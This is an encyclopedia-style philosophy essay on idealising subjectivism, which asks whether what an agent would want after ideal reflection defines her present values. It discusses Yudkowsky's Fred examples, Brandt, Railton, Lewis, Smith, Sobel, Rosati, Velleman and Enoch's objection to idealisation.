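# Reflective idealisation of preferences: can what an agent would ideally want define its present values and the rules for changing them?

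## What it means to define present values by ideal ones

Moral philosophers have long distinguished what a person wants from what they would want with better information and more thought. Many think the improved wants are a better guide to what is good for the person. A more ambitious proposal comes from metaethics, the study of what values are and what makes claims about them true. On this proposal, what a person values today approximates what they would want after ideal reflection, and some of their values serve as standards for judging which changes of mind along the way are improvements.

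An *actual want* is a desire or preference that someone has now, before any idealisation, and it can miss what the person is after. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's *decision* and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. We could say that Fred wanted the box with the diamond and picked A only because he guessed wrong, or that he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Both descriptions lead to box B, but the first refers to a want Fred already has and the second to a choice he never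 made.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a case that depends more on the hypothetical want. Someone would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Eating some might well benefit this person even without the desire, and they have made no bad guess that could be corrected. One could insist that the person already wants to eat enjoyable things, which would make the pineapple another box B. That is reasonable for fruit but less convincing for a career or a religion, where experience may change what people fundamentally care about as well as their view of how to get it.

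### The parts of the proposal

The proposal has four parts: a starting mind, an idealisation, the ideal wants that result, and the claim that present values approximate those wants. The *starting mind* is the agent as she is, including her blind spots. The *idealisation* is an imagined change that puts her in a better position to judge. For example, Fred learns which box holds the diamond, or the person who has never tasted pineapple takes a bite. *Ideal wants* are the desires the better-placed agent would have, either for herself or for her present self. The definition includes desires for her present self because Fred, once he has the diamond, doesn't want to open box B, but he can still want his ignorant self to open it.

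In symbols, let *a* be the actual agent, *I* the idealisation, and *W* a function from an agent to that agent's wants. Then *W*(*a*) stands for her actual wants and *W*(*I*(*a*)) for her ideal wants. The claim about her *present values*, *V*(*a*), is that

*V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*)).

This definition distinguishes present values from actual wants. Fred actually wants box A, but few people would list it among the things he values. The idealisation *I* could be anything from supplying one missing fact to supplying all of them. Everything to the right of the ≈ sign describes a person's psychology under hypothetical conditions. A person could accept that there are facts about what she would want after reflection and still deny that they have anything to do with what she values.

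The formula does not yet distinguish good changes in what people want from bad ones, such as those caused by flattery or a blow to the head. The proposal therefore also needs *meta-values*, which are standards for which values to have and which changes to them to accept. Yudkowsky illustrates them with another story about Fred. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. In the example of the boxes, Fred lacked a relevant fact. Here he may have all the relevant facts, but his own standard for which desires to keep counts against his desire to kill Steve.

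### What the words "and because" add

The general view behind the proposal is sometimes called idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would hold certain evaluative attitudes towards it after undergoing some idealisation. Evaluative attitudes include desires, judgements, commitments and plans, and versions of the view differ over which of them count. "Relative to an agent" means roughly that the thing gives this agent a reason to act, whether or not it gives anyone else one.

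Without the words "and because", what remains is the claim that the things valuable for the agent are the same things she would favour after idealisation. People who reject subjectivism altogether could accept this. Suppose friendship has value whatever anyone thinks of it, and anyone with complete information would know this and want friends. Idealised agents would then want something valuable, but their wanting it would be a response to its value and would contribute nothing to it. "And because" excludes this view by making the idealised attitude the reason the thing is valuable. Agreement among all ideal agents would not show which view is right, since they might agree because they all detect the same value or because their minds happen to work alike.

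Any appeal to ideal wants can be read in two ways. On the *constitutive reading*, ideal wants make things valuable for the agent, while on the *tracking reading*, they are only good evidence of what is valuable for the agent. Sobel similarly distinguishes subjectivists about well-being as those who think that the right sort of desire grounds, and does not merely track, what is good for a person. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, starts from a version of subjectivism that is also constitutive, on which a thing is good for someone if and only if, because, and to the extent that she values it under the proper conditions.

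The two readings differ on whether a person's ideal self can be wrong about value. If ideal wants track value, a fully reflective person can still be wrong about what is valuable for her. If they constitute it, her ideal self cannot be wrong, though she can be badly wrong about what her ideal self would want. The readings also differ on whether different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. The constitutive reading suggests that they would, which not all of its supporters welcome. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He denies that on his theory different dispositions would have made for different values, but concedes that it "comes too close for comfort".

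The tracking reading gives little reason to define present values by ideal ones. If ideal wants only track value, then present values are better described as rough approximations to the value itself. For comparison, a cheap thermometer and an expensive one usually agree because both respond to the temperature, so nobody would define the cheap one's reading as an approximation to the expensive one's. The proposal fits naturally with the constitutive reading, so its defenders must explain why a hypothetical want should have authority over an actual one, a challenge that the philosopher David Enoch pressed in 2005.

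Philosophers still dispute how to draw the line between subjective and objective theories. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel 2025), Wall criticises the existing ways of drawing it and proposes a test that is also based on grounding. On this test, subjectivists hold that attitudes that need no warrant help to ground a person's well-being.

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges (1861). Later versions come from Henry Sidgwick (*Methods of Ethics*, 1874), Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986), Lewis (1989) and Yudkowsky (2004).

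### Good for her, a reason for her, valued by her now

What a person would ideally want might determine what is good for them, what they have reason to do, or what they value now. Writers often shift between these claims without marking the change, but an argument that works for one can fail for another.

Self-sacrifice shows that what a person has reason to do can differ from what is good for her. A mother may know everything about donating a kidney and still want to give one to her son. If reasons depend on informed desires, she has a reason to do it, but it would be odd to infer that losing the kidney is good for her. Sobel notes that subjectivists about well-being therefore tie a person's good to only some of her informed desires, and that they have found it hard to say which. Subjectivists about reasons have mostly seen no need for such a restriction.

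What a person values now is different from what would be good for her or what she has reason to do. Fred's case makes this difference hard to see. Yudkowsky observes that the Fred who knows about box B is so similar to the real Fred that people skip the hypothetical and say in the present tense that Fred wants box B. In the pineapple example, the present tense no longer sounds natural. Pineapple would plausibly be good for the person, and she probably has some reason to try it. But it is at least a stretch to say that she values pineapple today because of a bite she has not yet taken, and a theory that allows this may end up counting nearly every mental state as a hidden want.

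Most of the debate about idealisation concerns a person's good. Most subjectivists in that debate have held that a person's good depends on the attitudes they would have under ideal conditions. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) notes this and argues against them, and Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, also holds that subjectivists should stick to actual attitudes. Philosophers have also written plenty about what it is to value something, and Tenen lists several accounts, but they have neglected the question of whether ideal wants can define what a person values now.

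Ordinary accounts of valuing can do without ideal wants. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, criticises one such account, by Samuel Scheffler. For Scheffler, someone who values opera for its own sake believes that opera is valuable, is prone to emotions about it, feels those emotions to be fitting, and tends to treat facts about opera as reasons for action. Kubala would drop the belief requirement. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but while living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship he ends up following the matches in pubs and feeling frustrated, without embarrassment, when Spain scores in the final. He still says no when asked whether football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala argues that if Rafael goes on caring about the matches after the tournament, he values football even though he doesn't believe it is valuable.

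Neither account refers to a better-informed self. Both imply that the person who has never tasted pineapple does not value it, and that Fred, who has no feelings about box A as such, never valued it. Someone who defines present values by ideal wants needs a case that these accounts get wrong.

Kelley retells an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Someone believes that being a philosopher is good for her because she expects it to bring fortune and fame. She would drop this belief if she knew what the life is like. On Dorsey's account, she does not value being a philosopher even now, because a person values a thing if and only if she would believe it good for herself once her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be.

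In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Kelley explains that a theorist can idealise a person's values, so that her good depends on what she would value if she were fully informed, or idealise valuing, so that what she actually values is determined by what she would think under better conditions. Dorsey idealises only valuing, and Kelley finds it somewhat surprising that the resulting theory has had so little scrutiny.

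The proposal about present values also draws a conclusion about the present from a hypothetical. But it requires only an approximate match where Dorsey requires an exact one, and it uses wants where Dorsey uses beliefs about one's own good. Because it uses wants, it avoids Kelley's main objection. Felicity is a philosophy professor who was convinced by arguments in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She later has a happy marriage, genuine friends and a talent for the piano, but never changes her mind. If to value something is to believe it good for oneself, Felicity values nothing, and if her good depends on what she values, nothing in her later life benefits her, which is very hard to accept. But Felicity still wants many things, and she need not lose those wants on reflection.

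Ideal wants can define present values only if we can say what the ideal agent wants without already knowing what it is to value something. Lewis explains values in terms of valuing, and lists "what is valuing?" as a separate question that he still has to answer. Answering it by pointing to what an ideal agent would *value* would be circular.

Michael Smith had argued, roughly, that what someone values is what she would desire if she were fully rational. In 1996 Holton objected that the Muggletonians, a seventeenth-century English sect, took the path of Reason to be the path to evil. They believed that their fully rational selves would become Satan and blaspheme against God, but they did not value blasphemy. Smith and John Bigelow replied the next year that Holton had read too much rationalism into the position. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) has since given up his earlier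 answer to a related question, whether reasoning can fault a desire for something for its own sake.

A more direct reply appeals to the Muggletonians' meta-values, their own standards for how their values may change. The change that produces the blaspheming self violates those standards, so that self's wants are not their ideal wants. But anyone who dislikes where an argument is heading could use the same reply to reject it.

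## The idealising step: what is changed in the agent

Whether the Muggletonians are a problem for the proposal depends on how becoming rational would have changed them. Anyone who defines an idealisation has to say what changes in the agent, what stays the same, and whether the wants that count are those the improved agent has for herself or those she has for the person she used to be. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith gave different answers, so an objection that defeats one version may not apply to another.

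### Brandt: exposing desires to facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tests desires one at a time. The agent repeatedly brings to mind the information that bears on a desire, as vividly as possible and at moments when it could affect her. Brandt called this *cognitive psychotherapy*, although it needs no therapist. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not.

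Suppose a woman can't stand dogs because one bit her when she was four, though she doesn't believe that most dogs bite. Her aversion might fade if she often and vividly pictured how the dogs she meets really behave. It is irrational if it would fade, but if it would remain, it is rational, whatever its origin.

Brandt changes rather little in the agent. The agent gains only the information available to her, which for Brandt meant roughly the science of her day, evidence she could obtain, and logic. She also attends to it more closely. The rest of her psychology stays the same, and nobody may use praise, rewards or authority to influence the process. The wants that count are those she still has afterwards. Brandt could therefore claim to criticise even what the agent wants for its own sake without importing any values.

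A drawback of Brandt's account is that whether a desire counts as rational depends on how stubborn it is. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes his statement that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". If no amount of thinking about lung disease would weaken a smoker's craving, the craving counts as rational. Piper objects that Brandt cannot separate desires that would actually fade from those that would only conceivably fade, since both claims are about hypothetical circumstances. But the distinction seems to hold even in hypothetical cases. A sugar cube that has never been near water would actually dissolve in it, which is a stronger claim than that we can conceive of its dissolving. A more serious problem is that hardly anyone has put their desires through Brandt's process, so in practice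 we mostly have to guess which ones would survive.

### Railton: the informed self as adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) changes much more. He gives an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and of the laws that govern them. The resulting agent, A+, never errs about which means serve his ends. Railton does not give him any new ends directly, though some of his desires will change as he learns more. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he found himself in A's position.

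Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie cannot tell from how he feels, and that milk is hard to digest and would make things worse. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help, even with his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that leads him to drink them. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though Lonnie wants milk.

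Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants match his interests. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain it, since Lonnie would feel no better if he were convinced that he needed milk.

Railton does not simply ask what A+ wants for himself, because he thinks idealisation changes A's needs as well as his judgement. A+ presumably wants no more information, because he already has all of it and knows that he does. A still lacks a great deal of information, and A+ may well want him to learn more.

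*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives a more everyday example. Someone wants to go to the cinema but doesn't know when the film starts. Suppose we define an action as valuable for her if and only if she would want to do it if she were fully informed. She would then already know the times and have no wish to look them up, so looking them up has no value for her. This is plainly wrong, since she may miss the film if she doesn't look them up.

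The philosopher Robert Shope named this mistake the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. It means defining a feature of a situation by what would happen under a certain condition, when bringing about that condition would change the feature. Here the condition is full information, which removes the need to look up the times. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) points out that Railton designed his formula to avoid this. The fully informed film-goer doesn't need the listings but can still want her uninformed self to check them.

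The formula *V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*)) does not show this distinction. Let *W*(*x*, *y*) stand for what *x* wants *y* to want or do in *y*'s circumstances. The faulty definition uses *W*(*I*(*a*), *I*(*a*)), the ideal self's wants for herself. Railton's version uses *W*(*I*(*a*), *a*), so that

*V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*), *a*).

This works only if the adviser takes the film-goer's ignorance into account. Otherwise, an adviser who knows that the film starts at 7:40 might want her to turn up at 7:40, and looking up the time would again have no value. Railton can avoid this because A+ has to consider A's actual condition, which includes what A doesn't know. Someone who doesn't know the time could arrive at 7:40 only by a lucky guess. But A+ must keep his own knowledge while considering A's condition, or Lonnie-Plus would end up wanting milk.

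Railton's account is less clearly constitutive than one might expect. He calls the facts that Lonnie-Plus relies on, such as Lonnie's tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of various drinks, the *reduction basis*. He says that these facts, not Lonnie-Plus's wants, make it true that clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth. The laws of physics explain the physicist's judgement, not the other way round. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), similarly describes values on Railton's account as constituted by natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions.

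On this description A+ resembles a very good instrument, which suggests the tracking reading. But many of the facts he detects are about A's own dispositions, and they count as A's interests because A+ would base his wants for A on them. Railton's view therefore falls somewhere between the two readings. He also says that A's actual wants can be "better or worse approximations of what is best for him", which is close to the claim about present values, except that the wants approximate A's good.

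### Lewis and Smith: imagination and coherence

Lewis's schematic definition of value leaves open what conditions are ideal for valuing. His answer in 1989 was full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. On this view, to find out whether a life of solitude is a value, we have to imagine it as thoroughly as we can, including what it would be like to live it. Sobel reports the thought behind this, which is that when we are unsure whether something is good for us, we often try to imagine it more fully and assume that doing so improves our judgement.

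Lewis changes how well the agent imagines something and leaves the rest of her dispositions as they were. He then asks whether she values it, which in his view is to desire to desire it. An addict may want a drug badly but wish he did not, so he desires it without valuing it. Explaining valuing in terms of desire also keeps the theory from being circular. The attitudes that count are "ours", and Lewis treats who "we" are as a further question, since "we" could be anything from the speaker alone to all of humanity. In a theory of one agent's present values, "we" has to mean that agent.

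Smith's idealisation, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also changes how the agent's desires fit together. His fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified by adding some and dropping others. For example, a man might want to help people who have lost their homes to flood, fire or earthquake, but have no such desire about people driven out by drought. A general desire to help people made homeless by disaster would make sense of his three existing desires and lead him to want to help the drought victims too. In Smith's view, gaining these desires could make the man more rational even if he learned no new fact about droughts.

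Like Railton, Smith asks what the improved agent would want the actual one to do in the actual one's circumstances. But he holds much less of the agent's psychology fixed, because he hoped that fully rational agents would end up with the same desires wherever they started. This hope came from a puzzle he set out in a 1989 symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston. Three claims seem true but are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with motivation, and motivation requires desire. If the judgement that an act is right is a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational, it can be a belief and still bear on what a rational person wants. But such beliefs share a subject matter only if different people's rational selves agree.

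That ambition makes Smith's version a risky model for present values. If everyone's fully rational self wants the same things, it is hard to say why those wants belong to one person's present outlook more than to anyone else's. By contrast, Brandt's woman with the aversion to dogs is recognisably the same person after she has thought about dogs.

### Sobel: too many selves and too many lives

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the full-information approach is "unworkable". The paper is about whether a fully informed self could determine what is good for a person. Sobel later defended idealisation against Enoch, but that debate was about whether subjectivists have a reason to idealise.

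One objection is that idealisation produces too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, and so would that of her fully informed self, so she would have a different adviser for each moment of her life. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives a case that shows how much these advisers can differ. It uses Richard Arneson's idealisation, which takes a person's preferences about her own life to be those she would have after long, calm and error-free deliberation with all the pertinent information.

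Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school instead. If he went, he would become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve measures how well each outcome satisfies a set of preferences on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An outcome gets 0.8 if Paul would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. By his artist's preferences, staying a struggling artist who cares about art gets 0.8, and becoming a successful banker who cares about banking gets 0.3. If he became that banker, the banker's life would get 1 by his new preferences.

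Both sets of preferences are already ideal, so more information would not settle which set to use. If we go by Paul's present preferences, we may later judge his life by values that are by then alien to him. If we go by his later ones, we ignore his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. We also can't add up the scores, because each set of preferences sets the 0 and 1 of its own scale. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of welfare based on a list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise.

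The objection has less force against a definition of present values. Sobel and Voorhoeve are asking how well a person's life goes, and for that purpose it looks arbitrary to rely on the person as they are at one moment. A theory of what Paul values now has an obvious reason to idealise the Paul of today. Railton similarly ties interests to times. On his account, something is good for A at a given time if it would satisfy an interest whose reduction basis exists at that time. This reply works on both the constitutive and the tracking readings, but it leaves open whether today's Paul could develop into several different ideal selves.

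Muehlhauser and Williamson, writing about extrapolated volition, give a different reply. They distinguish an idealised agent, who may be stipulated to have perfect knowledge and reasoning, from an extrapolated agent, who results from putting the actual agent through some process and need not be perfect. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they imagine simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and make trades. For example, the version who is a banker might accept a smaller flat if the version who is an artist drops his opposition to business school.

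They explicitly offer the parliament as a way of finding out what someone values, not as a definition of it. They want a method by which an artificial intelligence could learn a person's values with reasonable accuracy, and they concede that the parliament may not be adequate as a metaphysical account. On the constitutive reading, the number of seats and the voting rule would help to make things valuable for Paul, but it is hard to believe that painting could lose its value for him because someone gave the bankers an extra seat. If the parliament only tracks his values, some ways of allocating seats are simply more accurate than others. The parliament therefore answers the too-many-voices objection only on the tracking reading.

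Two more of Sobel's objections concern how one person could come to know all the lives they have to compare. He argues that some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers living other lives can't experience this life as the Amish person does, because they already know about those options.

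The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel thinks this *amnesia model* is the best version available, but he objects that suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook formed by many other lives, may be so unlike living it that the adviser cannot judge it properly. He also thinks the process might drive her insane.

Stipulating that the adviser stays sane may not answer the worry about insanity. Perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable adviser exists. Railton could reply that madness is a human weakness and that A+ has unlimited powers. That makes it easier to believe that A+ could compare lives, but it also makes A+ less like A, and so less obviously someone whose wants should settle what A values.

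The parliament's members don't need amnesia, because each lives a different life. But no member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, and each may overrate or underrate parts of it. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that this might be fatal to a metaphysical account. For their own purpose, it may be enough if the members' combined knowledge leads to a good outcome, but this reply again depends on the tracking reading. They add that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would end in madness.

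A defender of the constitutive reading does better to question Sobel's premise about experience. People often judge a way of life reasonably well without having lived it. Someone who has been addicted to heroin knows more about the craving than someone who has not, but the strength of that craving would be an odd reason for the rest of us to try heroin. Lewis's version also seems less demanding, since it requires acquaintance only with the thing under consideration, not with every possible life. But imagination is probably least reliable when the choice is between two very different lives, such as life in a monastery and life with a large family. The defender may then have to say that there is no fact about which one the person would ideally want.

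Sobel's remaining objection is that the ideal self might decide that the actual self would be better off dead. An adviser may sometimes be right to recommend death, but the ideal self may do so because she is used to something so much better. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare her to someone considering what their life would be like after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The drop from their present life may stop them from seeing how good the later life would be in itself.

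Muehlhauser and Williamson doubt that the parliament solves this, since all its members could share the bias. One reply is that an ideal self who finds the actual one pitifully limited would do better to want her to become less limited than to recommend death. That helps only where improvement is possible. Another reply is that the ideal self misjudges the actual life. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the ideal self may be counting as a loss a life that was never hers to lose. She would not make this mistake if she fully understood what the life is like for the person living it.

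The tracking reading makes that correction easy to justify, since the bias makes the adviser's wants less accurate. A constitutive theorist cannot appeal to how good the life really is, but she can still say that an adviser who lacks an accurate grasp of the life as it is lived is not yet fully informed. But if the adviser has that grasp and still prefers death for her actual self, the theorist has nothing left to correct.

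### Rosati: would the informed self still be her?

Connie Rosati argued against full-information accounts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, separates two lines of argument. One is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care about what her fully informed self wants.

If a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to order a chocolate pie.

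Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser is even possible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness is also choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to take on one character after another, and Rosati thinks such an adviser would have no personality left from which to prefer either. Comparing ice creams is easier. Sobel describes how a careful tester would have people cleanse their palates and would vary the order of the flavours, which works because tasting liquorice does not permanently change the taster's preferences.

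Norlin thinks Rosati has shown the adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such an adviser need not have feelings the actual person is incapable of having.

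This moves back towards Brandt, and it works on both readings. But it means that if the tactless woman cannot grasp her friends' hurt, their feelings may play no part in what she ideally wants. That may be a serious fault in a theory of her good, but it could be the right result for a theory of what she values now, since she may not value their feelings.

A woman might wish she were kinder. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so mishandle the question of what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals should count among her motives. The woman who wants to be kinder then has a reason of her own to listen to an adviser with more empathy. In the terms of the proposal, Beaulieu includes the woman's meta-values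 in the starting mind.

Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a Person's Good*, goes further and rejects the premise that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments from Rosati for this premise and finds that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, the adviser's wants could indicate a person's good even if they could never motivate her. But this does little to show that those wants define her present values. It would be very strange to say that someone who could never care about friendship values it, even if friendship is good for him. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the thought that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. A theory that uses an adviser's wants to say what a person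 already values needs at least that much connection between those wants and the person's own ends.

### Velleman: many ways to know the same fact

Even if the adviser is possible and recognisably the same person, there may be no single answer to what she would want. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, pointed out that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that how we represent them affects what we want. A surgeon can tell a patient that ninety in a hundred people survive an operation or that ten in a hundred die. The patient could also watch a film of the operation or read an account by someone who has been through it. Brandt requires the patient to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way, but it isn't clear which representation would be ideal, since the most vivid one may just be the most frightening.

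Making an agent fully informed raises a related problem. No actual person can know everything, so the agent would have to change a lot to do so. Many different changes would let her hold all the information, and they might leave her with different desires. The question of what she would want if she knew everything may therefore have several answers, depending on which change was made.

We could let the adviser consider the facts under every representation. The surgical patient would hear both statistics and notice that they are equivalent, which might well cancel the effect of the wording. This is less promising for films and first-person accounts, since it is not obvious when she has seen enough of them, or the right mixture.

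Railton had already suggested two reasons to expect fairly definite answers. First, we are often confident about how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A large change could be a series of small ones, so we might be able to work out step by step what A+ would want. This assumes that the order of the steps makes no difference (no path dependence), which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Second, people who become more alike in their beliefs tend to become more alike in their desires, so if A+'s beliefs are fully specified, his desires may be largely settled too. But this is only a tendency, and Velleman's argument is about people who share all their factual beliefs but picture the facts differently.

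A constitutive theorist can accept some indeterminacy. She could say that a person ideally wants something only if they would want it under every reasonable way of informing them. The surgical patient may want to recover under all of these but want the operation under only some. Recovery is then among her ideal wants, and there is no fact about whether the operation is. Railton similarly allows that A+ may find several sets of wants for A equally appealing, and he regards this as harmless pluralism about what is best for A.

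On the tracking reading, we could instead look for the representation that most accurately shows how good the operation would be for her. We could also let differently informed versions of her vote in a parliament and treat the result as an estimate of that.

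## Why ideal wants should count for more than actual ones

Suppose there is a definite answer to what a person would want if she were better informed. She does not have that want now and may never have it, so there must be a reason for it to override the wants she does have. On the tracking reading, the obvious reason is that a better-informed judge of value is more likely to be right. The constitutive reading can't use this reason, and Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) argued that most constitutive theories have no other.

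### The watch

Someone who wants to know the time can charge her watch's battery or have the mechanism cleaned. These steps make sense because the time does not depend on the watch, so a watch with a weak battery runs slow relative to the actual time. If the time were whatever this watch showed, the watch could never be slow. Cleaning it might change the time but could not make the reading more accurate.

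Enoch's targets are *response-dependence* theories, on which facts about value or reasons consist in facts about our responses, such as our desires. If a person's wants make things valuable for her, they resemble the watch that determines the time. There is no independent fact about what is valuable for her that better wants could track more accurately, so the ordinary reason for improving a procedure does not apply. To conclude that idealisation has no justification, Enoch also has to show that no other reason supports it. He goes through the candidates he finds in the literature, rejects most of them, and challenges his opponents to produce a new one.

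If Enoch is right, subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual wants, but relying on them leads to implausible verdicts. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. Relying on informed wants leads to better verdicts, but on Enoch's view only people who think value is independent of what anyone wants have good reasons to prefer them.

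### Four reasons for idealising

Enoch calls our reason for repairing the watch the *natural answer*. It is a good reason, but only on the tracking reading.

Another possible reason is that informed wants give the right verdicts. They explain why the marriage would be bad for the woman, and why a man has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that all the verdicts are correct, but replies that many theories could give the same ones, so we need some other reason to prefer this theory.

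Enoch's more serious complaint is that the appeal to verdicts is ad hoc. Subjectivists usually start from a thought about actual people, for example that a person's good must engage her, or that her reasons must be able to explain what she does. Enoch thinks this favours actual wants. When actual wants give bad verdicts, subjectivists switch to ideal ones, which the original thought never supported. He accepts that better verdicts would have been reason enough to idealise if the original thought had been neutral between actual and ideal wants.

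Sobel doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed agent would want, and someone rigging a theory would pick an idealisation with more predictable results. This is a fair point about motives, but a theory can be ad hoc even if its supporters adjusted it in good faith, so Sobel still needs a positive reason to idealise.

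Enoch next considers how we ordinarily justify our judgements, including a habit Lewis relied on, which is to imagine a thing more fully before we judge it. Enoch agrees that we have this habit but explains it differently. He thinks we implicitly believe in values that are independent of us, and use our imagination to detect them. That belief could explain the habit even if it were false, just as a sailor's belief in an island can explain why he studies a chart before setting out for it, even if the island doesn't exist.

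Another explanation, from Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization*, is that desires for things we are poorly acquainted with lead to choices that do not satisfy us for long. This seems at least as plausible as Enoch's. Someone who spends a week in a town before buying a house there is probably worried about being unhappy there, and need not have any view about whether the town's value is independent of her.

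The last candidate is revision, in which a theorist admits that ordinary thought treats value as independent, argues that this is a mistake, and proposes a replacement that keeps as much of the old practice as possible, including our habit of trusting informed wants. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not threaten this approach, so his official conclusion covers only theories presented as descriptions of what we have meant all along. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton offered their theories in a revisionary spirit, as did Bernard Williams, who tied a person's reasons to what would motivate them after sound deliberation. If Sobel is right, Enoch's conclusion does not apply to several of the best-known idealisers.

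Revision creates a problem for the proposal about present values, though. A revisionary theorist recommends that we use "what someone values" to mean something close to that person's ideal wants. That might be useful, but it would not show that a woman who sincerely denies valuing pineapple is wrong about what she values in the ordinary sense.

### Colours and mistakes

The philosopher Marko Jurjako defends idealisation against Enoch by comparing reasons with colours. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can still say which people and which conditions count. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, but we don't conclude that it has turned red, because we judge its colour by how it looks in daylight to someone with normal eyesight. So a property can depend on our responses even if only some of them determine it.

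This shows that response-dependence and idealisation are compatible, but it doesn't explain why the selected responses should be the ones that count, which is what Enoch asked. For colours there is a fairly good answer. We use colour words to recognise things again and to describe them to each other, and responses in daylight suit those purposes because they are stable and widely shared. It is harder to find a similar purpose for wants, because people can disagree about whether pineapple is good without the problem they would have if they disagreed about the colour of a car.

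Jurjako also denies that talk about reasons commits us to independent facts. He thinks it commits us only to the possibility of being wrong about our reasons, and that a theory based on ideal responses allows for this because actual and ideal responses can differ. *On the limits of idealized values* also describes room for mistakes about what to value as a main attraction of idealising.

But we may not need an ideal self to make room for mistakes. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues against Jurjako's 2024 book on reasons that a simpler subjectivism is enough. A traveller called Reisenger is in a great hurry and takes the shortest road. Through no fault of his own, he doesn't know that traffic or flooding there would make a longer road quicker. Reitsma holds that Reisenger reasons faultlessly, even though it would be advisable for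 him to take the longer road. What is advisable depends only on a desire he already has and on facts about the roads.

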